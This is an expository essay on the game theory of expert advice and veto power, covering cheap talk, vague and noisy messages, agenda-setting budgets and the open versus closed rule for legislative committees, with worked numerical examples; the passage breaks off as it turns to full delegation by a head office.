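# Advice and the power to refuse: cheap talk, vagueness and veto between an expert and a decision-maker

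## Who knows, who proposes and who can refuse

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and one branch of it deals with advice. An expert knows a fact that bears on a decision, and the decision-maker does not. The decision-maker has good reason to listen, but also to be wary, because the two want somewhat different things. Most of the theory lets the decision-maker do whatever he likes after hearing the expert. In practice, one side often makes a proposal that the other can accept or refuse but cannot change. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) lists political cases, such as treaties that an executive lays before a legislature and budgets that a board puts to the voters. The power to refuse a proposal is called a veto, and using it results in the status quo, the outcome that stands when a proposal fails.

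Either the expert or the uninformed party can hold the veto. When a mechanic proposes a repair, the expert is proposing and the uninformed party can refuse. The car's owner cannot tell a worn bearing from a sound one, and can only accept the repair or keep the car as it is. A legislature that can only pass or reject its committee's bill is in the same position. The roles are reversed when a homeowner draws up plans for an extension and needs the signature of a structural engineer, who knows better than he does what the ground will carry. She can advise him while he draws and refuse to sign at the end, but she cannot submit a design of her own. An auditor who advises a manager and can refuse to approve the accounts is in the engineer's position.

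A decision-maker with only a veto is in a different game from an advisor with only a veto. The car owner, who is the decision-maker, knows only what he can infer about the bearing from the mechanic's choice to propose this repair and no other, so the proposal also conveys information. The engineer, who is the advisor, has full knowledge of the ground when she decides whether to refuse. The person making the proposal lacks that knowledge, and anything he learns before proposing has to come from their conversation.

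### Why a biased expert cannot be exact

Both arrangements build on a simpler setting without a veto, in which the expert talks and the decision-maker then acts. The expert's messages are cheap talk, which means they are free to send and bind nobody, and the decision-maker cannot check them. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that a message need not be accurate, and the decision-maker is free to ignore it. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

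The unknown fact is the state, θ, which can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The decision-maker picks an action a and wants it to equal θ. The expert wants it to equal θ + b, where b is her bias. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action he or she wanted. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, use the example of a headquarters that sets capacity for a new product line and a regional manager who knows the local conditions and gains from running a larger division. If b = 0.05, the manager always wants five points more capacity, on a 100-point scale, than headquarters would if it knew θ.

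The theory's solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium ("equilibrium" for short), in which each side does its best given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other side's strategy wherever possible. Exact reports are not an equilibrium. If headquarters believed any number it heard, a manager who knew the state was 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the decision she wanted. Headquarters would learn to subtract 0.05, she would then report 0.50, and the reports would keep rising.

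Reporting in ranges can remove the manager's temptation to exaggerate. Suppose she has only the words "low", "middle" and "high", and headquarters responds to each word by matching its action to the average state in that range. To exaggerate at all, she has to choose the next word up. If the words are far enough apart, that would push the action so far past the point she wanted that she does better by telling the truth.

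An expert whose state t lies exactly on the border between two words must be indifferent between them, or the border would lie somewhere else. She wants the action t + b, and because her loss is a squared distance, she is indifferent only if t + b is halfway between the two actions that the words lead to. Each action is the midpoint of its interval. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one has length ℓ′, the actions are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2, and their average is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. Setting that equal to t + b gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so every interval is 4b longer than the one below it. An expert who always wants a higher action is therefore most precise when she reports a low state, because the decision-maker has no reason to suspect her of exaggerating.

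The lengths must also add up to 1. With N intervals, the successive increases total 2N(N − 1)b, and the first interval must have some length too, so 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1. At b = 0.05, this total is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so this manager can credibly distinguish at most three. The cutoffs fall at 0.133 and 0.467, and headquarters answers the three words with 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. A manager who knows the state to be 0.40 wants 0.45. The honest word gets her 0.300, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.733 she would get from the next word up.

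The decision-maker's expected loss in an equilibrium with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss he would have with N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. The expert's expected loss is higher by b², because the action matches the state on average and so is on average b below what she wants.

| Messages at b = 0.05 | Cutoffs | Decision-maker's loss | Expert's loss |
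|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | none | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.400 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Exact and believed (not an equilibrium) | – | 0 | 0.0025 |

Three words remove about four fifths of the loss from ignorance. Both sides would still prefer the outcome in the last row, where the expert's own loss would be a seventh as large. Aybas and Callander (2024) stress in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* that the expert in the Crawford–Sobel model would gladly give away her knowledge if she could. Imprecision in itself helps neither side. The expert needs it to be credible, and the coarse message is best only among the messages that the listener has reason to believe.

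Crawford and Sobel's result for this case, as *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) restates it, is that there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals up to the limit, and that from b = 1/4 upwards only empty talk remains. (Their general proof that interval equilibria exist had mistakes in it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, give a counterexample to some of its statements and a correct proof; the theorem stands.)

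That leaves several equilibria for the same bias. An uninformative one always exists, because if headquarters ignores everything, the manager may as well say anything. Jain and Roy defend the usual assumption that people play the finest equilibrium by arguing that both sides rank the equilibria in the same order, so neither has a reason to steer towards a coarser one. They concede that nothing rules out empty talk. The shared ranking also holds only before the expert knows the state. A manager who has already learned that the state is 0.13 wants 0.18, so she would do better with the two-word language, which gets her 0.20, than with the three-word language, which gets her 0.067.

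Laboratory experiments match the direction of the theory's predictions better than the exact amounts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that people share less information as interests diverge, but often still more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

A deeper objection is that the Crawford–Sobel model seems to describe a doctor and a patient poorly, because a decision-maker who learned the expert's favourite action could subtract the bias b and find his own. Aybas and Callander replace the single number the expert knows with a random path that links every possible action to an outcome. The expert sees the whole path, but the decision-maker knows only its starting point and general trend, so learning the expert's favourite action tells him little about the alternatives. If he chooses a different action,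 he may well get a worse outcome. In their equilibrium, the expert recommends the exact action she would have chosen with full authority, and the decision-maker follows her advice. The link between bias and imprecision therefore depends on the decision-maker being able to undo the bias once he has an exact answer. If he can't, a biased expert may give exact advice and still get her way.

The other condition is that the expert is free to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides the field into two traditions, cheap talk and truthful disclosure. In the second, which goes back to papers by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, the expert may withhold information or give only a range, but may not state anything false. Suppose the manager with b = 0.05 can make any true statement, and headquarters reads each one as sceptically as possible, taking "at least 0.3" to mean exactly 0.3. If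 the state is 0.40, every true statement must allow for 0.40, so none can push the action above 0.40, and she does best by saying "at least 0.40". Headquarters learns the state in every case and its loss is zero. Truthful disclosure is therefore complete under the same bias that limits cheap talk to three words, provided the listener knows which way the expert leans and reads each statement this sceptically.

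### Coarse, blurred and noisy messages

People call a message vague for different reasons, and the theory treats the cases separately. A coarse message gives a range with exact endpoints instead of a point, such as "The state is between 0.133 and 0.467." A blurred message, such as "He is tall," has no exact cutoff, since nobody can name the height at which it starts to be true. A noisy message is definite when sent but may get garbled or lost on the way.

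In *Why is Language Vague?*, Lipman (2025) uses "vague" only for blurred messages, so he counts "above six feet" as precise. He asks why ordinary language has so many blurred words when speaker and listener want the same thing. He models blur as chance, so the speaker is more likely to call a taller man "tall", but no height settles whether she will. He then shows that this randomising cannot help. If two people with the same aims use the best pair of strategies available, and the speaker's strategy mixes between definite rules, those rules must all do equally well, since otherwise she would drop the worse ones and both would gain. She can therefore keep to one of the rules, so that the listener knows exactly which heights "tall" covers and neither of them is worse off.

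In his example, a colleague must find a traveller, Mr X, at the airport. The speaker knows X's height and can use one of two words to describe it. The colleague can see who is taller than whom, though not by how much, and gets one guess. The best language uses one word for heights above the population median and the other for heights below it. The colleague approaches the tallest person in the group on hearing the first word and the shortest on hearing the second. With two strangers present besides X and all heights equally likely, this works 58 per cent of the time. In another equilibrium, one word means "of middling height" and the other "somewhere towards the extremes". On hearing the second, the colleague has to toss a coin between the tallest and the shortest, and this language works about 43 per cent of the time.

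Lipman thinks it absurd that every society has put up with an inefficient language for thousands of years, so he takes the theorem as a sign that the models are missing something, perhaps that people have a blurred view of the world to begin with. Égré and Spector (2024) reply in *Explaining vague language* that vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones on a different account of meaning, in which a listener updates probabilities on hearing a word. They hold that this does not contradict Lipman's theorem, because he defines vagueness differently. Lipman agrees with much of this, but observes that their account works only if the speaker finds it hard to report her own uncertainty directly. If she could report it freely, a language with sharp borders between degrees of uncertainty would do at least as well. That seems right, and it suggests that vagueness is useful because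 of the limits of human speakers and listeners.

None of this carries over to an expert with a bias. Lipman excludes differing aims at the start, because a speaker who wants something else has an obvious motive to hide things. The Crawford–Sobel expert sends coarse messages with sharp boundaries. Lipman points out that she does not blur them, since she strictly prefers one message in every state except the rare one that falls exactly on a border.

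*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea that noise can help communication to a puzzle of Roger Myerson's. Two parties with different aims cannot communicate at all by reliable messages, but they can by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the bird in only one of two states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether the bird got lost or was never sent, and that doubt moderates his response enough to make the sender willing to use the pigeon as agreed.

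Blume and colleagues put this into the Crawford–Sobel model. In their worked example b = 0.1, and ordinary cheap talk allows two intervals with a cutoff at 0.3, which leaves the decision-maker with an expected loss of 37/1200, or 0.0308. They then suppose that one message in 126 is replaced by a random one. The expert reserves one message for states between 0.04 and 0.32 and another for states above 0.32. Below 0.04 she picks at random from all the rest. A random replacement is practically never one of the two reserved messages, so the decision-maker trusts those completely and responds with 0.18 and 0.66. Any other message could be a true report of a state below 0.04 or an error, so he chooses 0.10, although the midpoint of the lowest interval is 0.02.

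Because the decision-maker hedges, an expert with a state near zero can now report honestly and get the action she wants, about 0.10. She is therefore willing to distinguish her state from higher ones, which makes three intervals possible where the rule 2N(N − 1)b < 1 allowed two. The finer division lowers the decision-maker's loss by 0.0028, while the stray messages raise it by 0.0004 and the need to hedge raises it by another 0.0015, leaving it at 36/1200. A messenger who sometimes loses letters would work as well as one who garbles them. The expert would stay silent when the state is very low, and silence could also mean that a letter was lost.

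In the uniform and quadratic setting, a small enough amount of noise permits an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any without noise. This holds for every bias b below 1/2, except the isolated values b = 1/(2N²) for whole numbers N above 1. When the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, ordinary cheap talk conveys no information, but any amount of noise short of certainty makes some communication possible. The best level of noise reduces the loss to b(1 − b)/3. Earlier work by Goltsman and colleagues had shown that even an impartial mediator passing messages between the two could not reduce it further.

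The gain is small. For the manager with b = 0.05, the floor is 0.01583, against 0.01593 for three plain words, an improvement of well under one per cent. Achieving it would require tuning the noise to about one message in 740. Her bias is close to 1/18, one of the values at which noise is useless, but even at b = 0.1 the gain is under three per cent. The two sides also have to settle on the right code, since a noisy channel generally has a continuum of equilibria with the same number of intervals. For small biases, then, noise matters more as proof that a clearer channel can lead to worse advice than as a practical measure for a head office.

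### What a veto does when everyone knows the facts

In the classic model of the veto, everyone is fully informed. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, based their model on American local budgets. A school superintendent proposes a level of spending, and the voters approve or reject it. If they reject it, the schools get an amount set by law. The superintendent wants the largest possible budget and knows the voters' preferences exactly.

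Suppose the decisive voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the legal fallback is 40, she accepts anything up to 160, because 160 is no further from 100 than 40 is. The superintendent proposes 160 and it passes. If the fallback is 0, he can get 200. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more the proposer can get, and the further the budget ends up from the one she would have chosen herself. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that if agencies still write the proposals, a fallback of zero may raise spending on any programme that legislators are unwilling to lose. This was awkward for budget reformers of the day, who wanted government programmes to be justified periodically from zero.

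Romer and Rosenthal were also developing a test of the theory when they published. Oregon law tied each school district's fallback budget to its 1916 spending, increased by six per cent a year. If the proposer has the power described in the model, districts with a small 1916 base should now be spending more than otherwise similar ones, whereas the base should make no difference if voters can get the budget that the median voter wants. In 2004 Cameron and McCarty reported systematic support for many predictions of this family of models across various institutions.

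Suppose the proposer has an ideal point of his own rather than always wanting more. A veto holder whose ideal is p accepts anything between the status quo s and its mirror image 2p − s, and the proposer offers the acceptable point nearest to his own ideal. The veto holder never refuses, because the proposer knows beforehand which offers would fail. Cameron and McCarty warn against reading this as weakness. The veto shifts outcomes towards the veto holder's wishes even when it is never used, so the number of vetoes does not measure its value. They also cite a proof by Primo that, when everyone is fully informed, repeated rounds of proposal and refusal end in the same offer as a single round, so the veto holder gains nothing by refusing and waiting for a better offer.

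To illustrate the rule, suppose the expert with b = 0.05 has the right to propose, the status quo is s = 0.5, and the decision-maker can, for now, see θ. At θ = 0.8 he accepts anything from 0.5 to 1.1, so she gets her favourite, 0.85. At θ = 0.52 he accepts only outcomes between 0.50 and 0.54, so she gets 0.54 although she would like 0.57. At θ = 0.48 he accepts nothing above 0.5, so the status quo stays. The veto changes the outcome only for states between 0.45 and 0.55, where the status quo is already close to what he wants. In all other states the expert gets her favourite outcome. The decision-maker's average loss is 0.0023, compared with 0.0025 without a veto.

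If the decision-maker doesn't observe θ, he can't calculate the far end of his acceptance range, 2θ − s. He can then tell whether a proposal improves on the status quo only by considering why the expert would have made it.

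## A legislature that can only pass or reject its committee's bill

A chamber that votes on a committee's bill under a closed rule has to draw this kind of inference. It may pass or reject the bill but not amend it, whereas under an open rule it can amend the bill freely. The chamber imposes the closed rule on itself. The US Constitution lets each house of Congress determine its own rules, so a majority could in principle vote to remove it. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority would agree to a procedure that seems to reduce its influence on policy.

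Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that the chamber gives up the right to amend in exchange for information. Committee members can become experts in their subject, but this takes effort, and they have little reason to make it if the chamber will use whatever they reveal to rewrite their bill. The chamber also can't simply trust its experts. Gilligan and Krehbiel quote Richard Fenno's 1966 study of the House Appropriations Committee, in which he described the chairmen's reputation for expertise as an asset they could exploit on the floor.

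In the model, the committee and the chamber are single players, and neither knows at first what a policy will achieve. In one example, an agriculture committee wants higher farm incomes than the chamber does. A farmer's income is the subsidy plus his other earnings, which nobody knows when the game begins. In the notation used so far, θ is the subsidy that would bring farm incomes to the level the chamber wants, and the committee wants a subsidy of θ + b.

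The chamber first commits itself to a rule. The committee then decides whether to learn θ at a cost k. The chamber can see whether the committee has learned θ, but not its value. Finally, the committee proposes a bill, and the chamber responds as the rule allows.

Under the open rule the bill is only a message, because a chamber that inferred a state of 0.80 from a bill of 0.85 would cut the bill to 0.80. This is the Crawford–Sobel game again, and at b = 0.05 the chamber's expected loss is 0.0159. Under the closed rule the chamber can't amend the bill, so the committee can let a bill reveal the state and still get it passed, as long as the chamber prefers that bill to the status quo.

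### What the chamber can infer from a bill

With s = 0.5 and b = 0.05 again, suppose the committee proposed θ + 0.05 in every state. The chamber could then find the state by subtracting 0.05 from the bill. Passing the bill would leave policy 0.05 away from what the chamber wants, and rejecting it would leave policy |θ − 0.5| away. The chamber would therefore reject the bill whenever the state lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

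When the state is further from the status quo, the committee gets its favourite outcome, as it would from an informed chamber, so it has no reason to disguise anything. The chamber passes 0.85 at θ = 0.80 and 0.25 at θ = 0.20, where both sides want a cut. At θ = 0.45, the committee's favourite is 0.50, which is already the status quo.

The difficulty starts just above the status quo of 0.50. A committee in state 0.52 wants 0.57, but the chamber would reject an honest bill of 0.57. The committee would do better to propose 0.60, which the chamber would be just willing to pass if it took the bill as an honest signal that the state is 0.55. Every committee with a state between 0.50 and 0.55 would do the same, since each wants something closer to 0.60 than to 0.50. But once they all propose 0.60, the average state behind that bill is only about 0.525, so the chamber prefers 0.50 and rejects the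 bill.

The bill of 0.60 can pass only if committees in higher states propose it too. If it comes from every state between 0.50 and 0.60, the average state is 0.55, halfway between the bill and the status quo, and the chamber is just willing to accept. Exact bills still can't resume at 0.60. If the chamber passed a bill of 0.66 as the honest proposal of a committee in state 0.61, a committee in state 0.59, which wants 0.64, would propose 0.66 as well. The next bill that passes must be high enough that committees in states below 0.60 still prefer the 0.60 bill. A committee in state 0.60 wants 0.65, so it is indifferent between 0.60 and 0.70, and 0.70 is the next bill. Committees in states between 0.60 and 0.65 propose it. A committee in state 0.65 wants exactly 0.70, and from there on exact bills work again.

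Krishna and Morgan (2001) used this equilibrium in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* to revise Gilligan and Krehbiel's results. With squared losses, the chamber only has to compare whether the bill or the status quo is closer to the average state, because the spread of states around that average adds the same loss to both.

| State | Outcome | Average state given the proposal | Distance to the bill | Distance to the status quo |
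|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | θ + 0.05 | exact | 0.05 | more than 0.05 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Above 0.65 | θ + 0.05 | exact | 0.05 | more than 0.15 |

The committee is indifferent at every border. When the state is 0.45, it wants 0.50 and gets it on either side of the border. At 0.50 it wants 0.55, halfway between 0.50 and 0.60, and at 0.60 it wants 0.65, halfway between 0.60 and 0.70. At 0.65 it wants 0.70 and gets it on either side. No committee proposes 0.55 or 0.65 in this equilibrium. If one did, the chamber would infer that the state is 0.50 and reject the bill, so no committee gains by proposing either.

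The chamber is worse off here because it doesn't know the state. In state 0.52, an informed chamber would reject any bill above 0.54. The uninformed chamber passes 0.60, even though the status quo is only 0.02 away from what it wants. It knows that it should refuse this bill in half of the states in which the committee proposes it, but it can't tell those states from the others.

The chamber's expected loss is the average squared gap between the outcome and the state. Outside the three pools, which cover a fifth of all states, the gap is 0.05, which contributes 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0 in the first pool, from 0.10 to 0 in the second and from 0.10 to 0.05 in the third. These pools contribute 0.000042, 0.000333 and 0.000292, bringing the total to 0.00267. In general the loss is b² + 4b³/3, where the first term is the square of the average gap, b, and the second is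 the gap's variance.

The chamber's loss is about six times as large under the open rule as under the closed rule. Most of the closed-rule loss is b², which arises because policy settles 0.05 above the chamber's wishes on average. The chamber would lose exactly b² if the committee could enact its favourite policy. If the chamber knew the state and kept its veto, its loss would be b² − 4b³/3. Not knowing the state therefore adds 8b³/3, or about 0.0003, to the loss of a chamber with a veto.

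### Which equilibrium

Gilligan and Krehbiel's own equilibrium is coarser. In the running example, the status quo stays in place for all states between 0.45 and 0.55, because the committee proposes bills that the chamber rejects. For states between 0.55 and 0.65 the committee proposes 0.70, and outside these ranges it proposes its favourite as before. This equilibrium passes the same checks. A committee in state 0.55 wants 0.60, so it is indifferent between the status quo of 0.50 and the bill of 0.70. The average state behind that bill is 0.60, so the chamber is just willing to pass it. The variance of the gap is 16b³/3, four times as large as before, and the chamber's loss is 0.0032.

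There are many other equilibria besides these two. In *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) show how to construct every equilibrium of the veto game. Each equilibrium divides the states into separating intervals, where the committee gets its favourite outcome, and pooling intervals, where the outcome is the same in every state. Wherever the outcome jumps, a committee at the border must be indifferent between the outcomes on either side. When the status quo is high enough that the committee would choose it in some state, as it is here, the construction starts at that state, s − b, and adds intervals in both directions.

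The chamber's willingness to accept only sets a minimum length for most pools, so many equilibria are possible. In plain cheap talk the decision-maker must answer each message with his own best action, so once the first cutoff is fixed, at most one second cutoff fits. Under a veto he only has to prefer the proposal to the status quo, so a range of second cutoffs may fit. This made it hard to tell which rule is better. Gilligan and Krehbiel compared the open rule with one veto equilibrium, while Krishna and Morgan compared it with another and reached a different conclusion. Nobody knew whether some third equilibrium would be better than both.

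Lubensky and Schmidbauer proved that none does if the standard is informativeness. They measure informativeness by the variance of the gap between outcome and state, because lower variance helps both sides if the average gap stays the same. Their result holds for the uniform and quadratic case with a status quo from b to 1 − 3b, or 0.05 to 0.85 when b = 0.05.

The proof depends on how far outcomes stray from what the committee wants within a stretch of states of length 4b, from s − b to s + 3b (0.45 to 0.65 in the example). Exact bills can't survive anywhere in this stretch, for the reasons just given. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the deviations are spread evenly between −0.10 and +0.10. An even spread of length L over a stretch of states of length L adds L³/12 to the variance, which is 0.00067 for L = 0.20. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the committee gets exactly its favourite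 outcome, 0.60, at the middle state, 0.55. This splits the stretch into two halves of length 0.10, which together add only 0.00017. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that there can be at most one such state inside the stretch. The middle is the best place for it because the sum of the cubes of the two parts' lengths is smallest when the parts are equal.

The most informative equilibrium is still not the best one for the chamber. In a footnote, Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe another equilibrium that is identical up to a state of 1 − 2b, but in which the committee proposes 1 − b in all higher states. In the example, the chamber passes nothing above 0.95, so the outcome stays at 0.95 for all states above 0.90. This matches the chamber's preferred outcome on average across those states. The chamber learns less about high states, but the reduction in bias more than makes up for this and lowers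 its loss to exactly b², or 0.0025.

It is hard to see why the committee would accept this ceiling. In state 0.98 it would like to propose 1.03, and the chamber would be much better off with 1.03 than with the status quo. To justify rejecting that bill, the chamber has to believe that the average state in which the committee would propose it is below 0.765, even though it knows that the committee proposes 0.95 in a state of 0.90. The definition of equilibrium allows the chamber to hold any belief about a bill that the committee never proposes in equilibrium. Lubensky and Schmidbauer note that Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium passes several standard tests of whether such beliefs are reasonable, which is a better reason to use it than its informativeness alone.

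| Arrangement at b = 0.05, s = 0.5 | Chamber's loss | Committee's loss before the cost of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed committee, either rule | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Informed committee, open rule | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Closed rule, Gilligan and Krehbiel | 0.0032 | 0.0007 |
| Closed rule, Krishna and Morgan | 0.0027 | 0.0002 |
| Closed rule with a ceiling at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

### Paying the committee to learn

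The last column shows how much expertise is worth to the committee. Under the open rule, learning the state reduces the committee's loss from 0.0858 to 0.0184, so it will learn the state if the cost k is below 0.0674. Under the closed rule, with Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, it will do so for k up to 0.0857. If k lies between these two figures, the chamber reduces its own loss from 0.0833 to 0.0027 by giving up its right to amend, because the committee becomes an expert only under the closed rule.

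When the cost of expertise is below 0.0674, the committee will specialise under either rule. The chamber still prefers the closed rule in this example because it learns more from the committee's bills under that rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument therefore has two independent parts. The closed rule can give the committee a reason to learn, and it can give an already expert committee a reason to reveal what it knows. At this modest bias the second part matters more, since the range of costs in which only the first applies is fairly narrow.

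Neither rule leads the committee to put in the right amount of effort. Under the open rule, the chamber gains as much from the committee's knowledge as the committee does, but the committee bears the whole cost of acquiring it and considers only its own gain. It therefore declines work that would be worthwhile for the two together when the cost is between 0.067 and 0.135. Under the closed rule, a strongly biased committee may learn too much, because part of its gain comes from the power to move policy its own way.

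Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that the closed rule suits moderate committees. As the committee's bias, b, grows, the chamber loses more from the tilt in policy, and the informational advantage of the closed rule shrinks. If the committee would specialise under either rule, their formulas imply that the open rule is better for the chamber once b exceeds about 0.157. With somewhat more extreme committees, the closed rule is still better if they would specialise only under that rule. With committees more extreme than that, the chamber should keep its right to amend, however hard expertise is to acquire.

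Krishna and Morgan's finer equilibrium removes this limit. They found that, when the committee has a single outlook, the chamber gains more from the information it gets under the closed rule than it loses from the bill's tilt, however much the two disagree. For example, take a bias b at which cheap talk allows two intervals. The chamber's loss is then 1/48 + b² under the open rule and b² + 4b³/3 under the closed rule, provided that the three pools fit below the highest state. The b² terms cancel, and 4b³/3 is less than 1/48 for every b below 1/4, the bias at which cheap talk stops conveying anything. Whether a legislature should trust an extreme committee with a closed rule therefore depends on which equilibrium its members would play.

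The two accounts imply different patterns in legislative records. If Gilligan and Krehbiel are right, closed rules should be rarer for bills from strongly biased sources. Using roll-call data from the US House, Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012) found that the further a sponsor's views were from the chamber's, the less likely the bill was to come up under a closed rule, though this left much of the variation unexplained. Among earlier studies, Dion and Huber found that more biased committees were more likely to get closed rules, while Krehbiel found the opposite.

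### Whether information is the reason

Gilligan and Krehbiel use the nineteenth-century House as an example. From 1868, members could bring up and pass a measure with a single motion, which needed a two-thirds vote. After 1883, a simple majority could adopt a "special order" from the Rules Committee that set the terms for debating a particular bill, and some of these orders prohibited all amendments. During this period, Congress was also making policy in unfamiliar areas, as national markets, large corporations and modern finance took shape. If restrictive rules help a chamber get expert advice, it makes sense that they spread when nobody could be sure what a law would do.

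But the House's growing workload is a simpler explanation for the same decades. Members introduced about 37,000 bills in the ten years to 1881 and about 81,000 in the ten years to 1901, and a chamber with twice as much business has a reason to cut debate whether or not its committees have any expertise. Woodrow Wilson wrote in 1907 that the House no longer debated because it did not have the time. Present practice is also hard to explain by information alone. Bloomberg Government, in *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills*, reports that the House Rules Committee has allowed essentially no open rules for a decade, under speakers of both parties, because leaders want to move bills through a polarised chamber with narrow majorities. Committees' expertise and biases surely varied over that decade, so they can't explain a practice that hardly changed.

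The theory also assumes that the chamber keeps its promise not to amend the bill. Once a bill of 0.85 has revealed a state of 0.80, a majority would like to amend the bill to 0.80, and if the committee expects this, it won't propose a bill that reveals the state exactly. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, point out that in practice the Rules Committee chooses the procedure after it has seen the bill. They repeat Gilligan and Krehbiel's defence that the Rules Committee makes such decisions so often that it has a reputation to protect. This is plausible if the body expects to deal with the same committees for years, but less so for a majority that may be about to lose its seats.

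If the chamber has a stronger power to commit, the case for the closed rule extends even to committees that Gilligan and Krehbiel would keep under the open rule. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers a committee so biased that it wants a higher policy whatever the state. The chamber can announce in advance how likely it is to reject each possible bill, and is bound by those probabilities. The best decision rule of any kind then has the form of a closed rule. A legislature can hand its procedure over to a Rules Committee, but it is harder to imagine one binding itself to reject a certain share of bills that it would rather pass.

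In *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, Hirsch and Shotts question Gilligan and Krehbiel's assumption that a committee's knowledge is useful for writing any bill on the subject. In the farm example, whoever learns what farmers earn elsewhere can use that figure to write any subsidy bill, so the chamber can use the committee's knowledge in its own bill. But much expertise applies only to a particular policy. Months of work on the details of one insurance scheme, for example, may be of no use for designing another. Hirsch and Shotts find that when knowledge is policy-specific, open rules are better at getting committees to specialise. This makes sense because the chamber cannot use the committee's knowledge in a different bill, and a committee facing an open rule needs a bill good enough that the chamber will not prefer to write its own.

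Gilligan and Krehbiel also take the committee's bias as given. If the chamber could appoint members who shared its aims, it would have no reason to give up its power to amend bills in order to get honest advice. Ambrus and colleagues add a lobbyist who holds the information, and use this to explain why a chamber might still want a biased committee. The chamber first chooses both the rule and the committee's bias, then the lobbyist talks to the committee, and the committee writes the bill. If the lobbyist's bias is small, the chamber does best with a closed rule and a committee that wants exactly what the lobbyist wants, because he will be frank with people who can act on his information as he would. A bill on bank regulation that needs inside knowledge from investment banks would then go to members with some sympathy for Wall Street.

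If the lobbyist's bias is somewhat larger, the chamber should keep the closed rule and appoint a committee whose preferences lie between his and its own. If his bias is large, the chamber should use an open rule and appoint a committee that leans against him. Such a budget committee will sometimes propose a low figure even though the lobbyist asked for a high one. Because the chamber knows this, it allows a fairly generous amount even after a low proposal, so a lobbyist whose real needs are modest has less to lose by admitting it. The unpredictable committee has the same effect as the unreliable messenger in the work of Blume and colleagues.

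### Two members who disagree

The analysis so far assumes that all committee members want the same policy. Many committees have some members who want more than the chamber does and others who want less, and the chamber can compare what they tell it. Krishna and Morgan found the opposite ranking of the rules for such committees. The open rule can be fully efficient, as can a modified rule that restricts amendments only somewhat, while the closed rule always leaves some inefficiency.

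Disagreement between two committee members can lead both to tell the truth. Suppose one wants 0.05 more than the chamber and the other 0.05 less. Both know the state and report it at the same time. If the reports agree, the chamber acts on them. If the high member reports 0.61 and the low member 0.60, one of them is lying, and the chamber can't tell which, but it can respond with 0.70. If the state was really 0.60, the high member wanted 0.65, and 0.70 is no better for him than the 0.60 that honesty would have got him. If the state was really 0.61, the low member wanted 0.56, and 0.70 is much worse for her than 0.61. The chamber can find a response of this kind for every pair of conflicting reports, so neither member gains by lying alone, both tell the truth, and the chamber's loss is zero.

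Under a closed rule, the chamber would not get this far even with complete knowledge. A member who writes the bill can still push it as far toward their own preference as an informed chamber will accept, as Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent does with the voters.

The weak point of the example is how the chamber responds to disagreement. Two well-informed members put the state at 0.60 and 0.61, and the chamber acts as though it were 0.70. If either member made a small honest mistake, policy would be well above what both reported. Krehbiel replied to Krishna and Morgan in 2001 that the signalling in their result for mixed committees was less plausible than in the earlier models, and Ambrus and colleagues mention several later papers with similar doubts. Krehbiel also pointed to the record, in which committees with mixed views are more likely to get restrictive rules, whereas Krishna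 and Morgan's result suggests they would get the open rule. The weaker equilibria that he and Gilligan had found for such committees fit this pattern, even though they waste information.

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested the two-member case in the laboratory using Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 model. Two committee members gave information to a legislature, which could take any decision under the open rule but could only choose between one member's proposal and a status quo under the closed rule. The members' information improved the legislature's decisions despite their biases, but more extreme biases reduced how much information got through. Lubensky and Schmidbauer read an earlier version of the experiment as giving some support to Gilligan and Krehbiel's approach. The effect of bias counts against full revelation as a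 description of what people do, because in the example above the chamber would learn the state exactly whether the biases were 0.05 or 0.10.

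## A head office deciding whether to keep a veto over its division manager

Under both the open and the closed rule, the legislature keeps a say over every bill. A company's head office can give up even the right to refuse and let its division manager decide. Under full delegation, the manager with b = 0.05 sets capacity at θ + 0.05 in every state. She has nobody to persuade, so she acts on everything she knows, and head office's loss is always b², or 0.0025.

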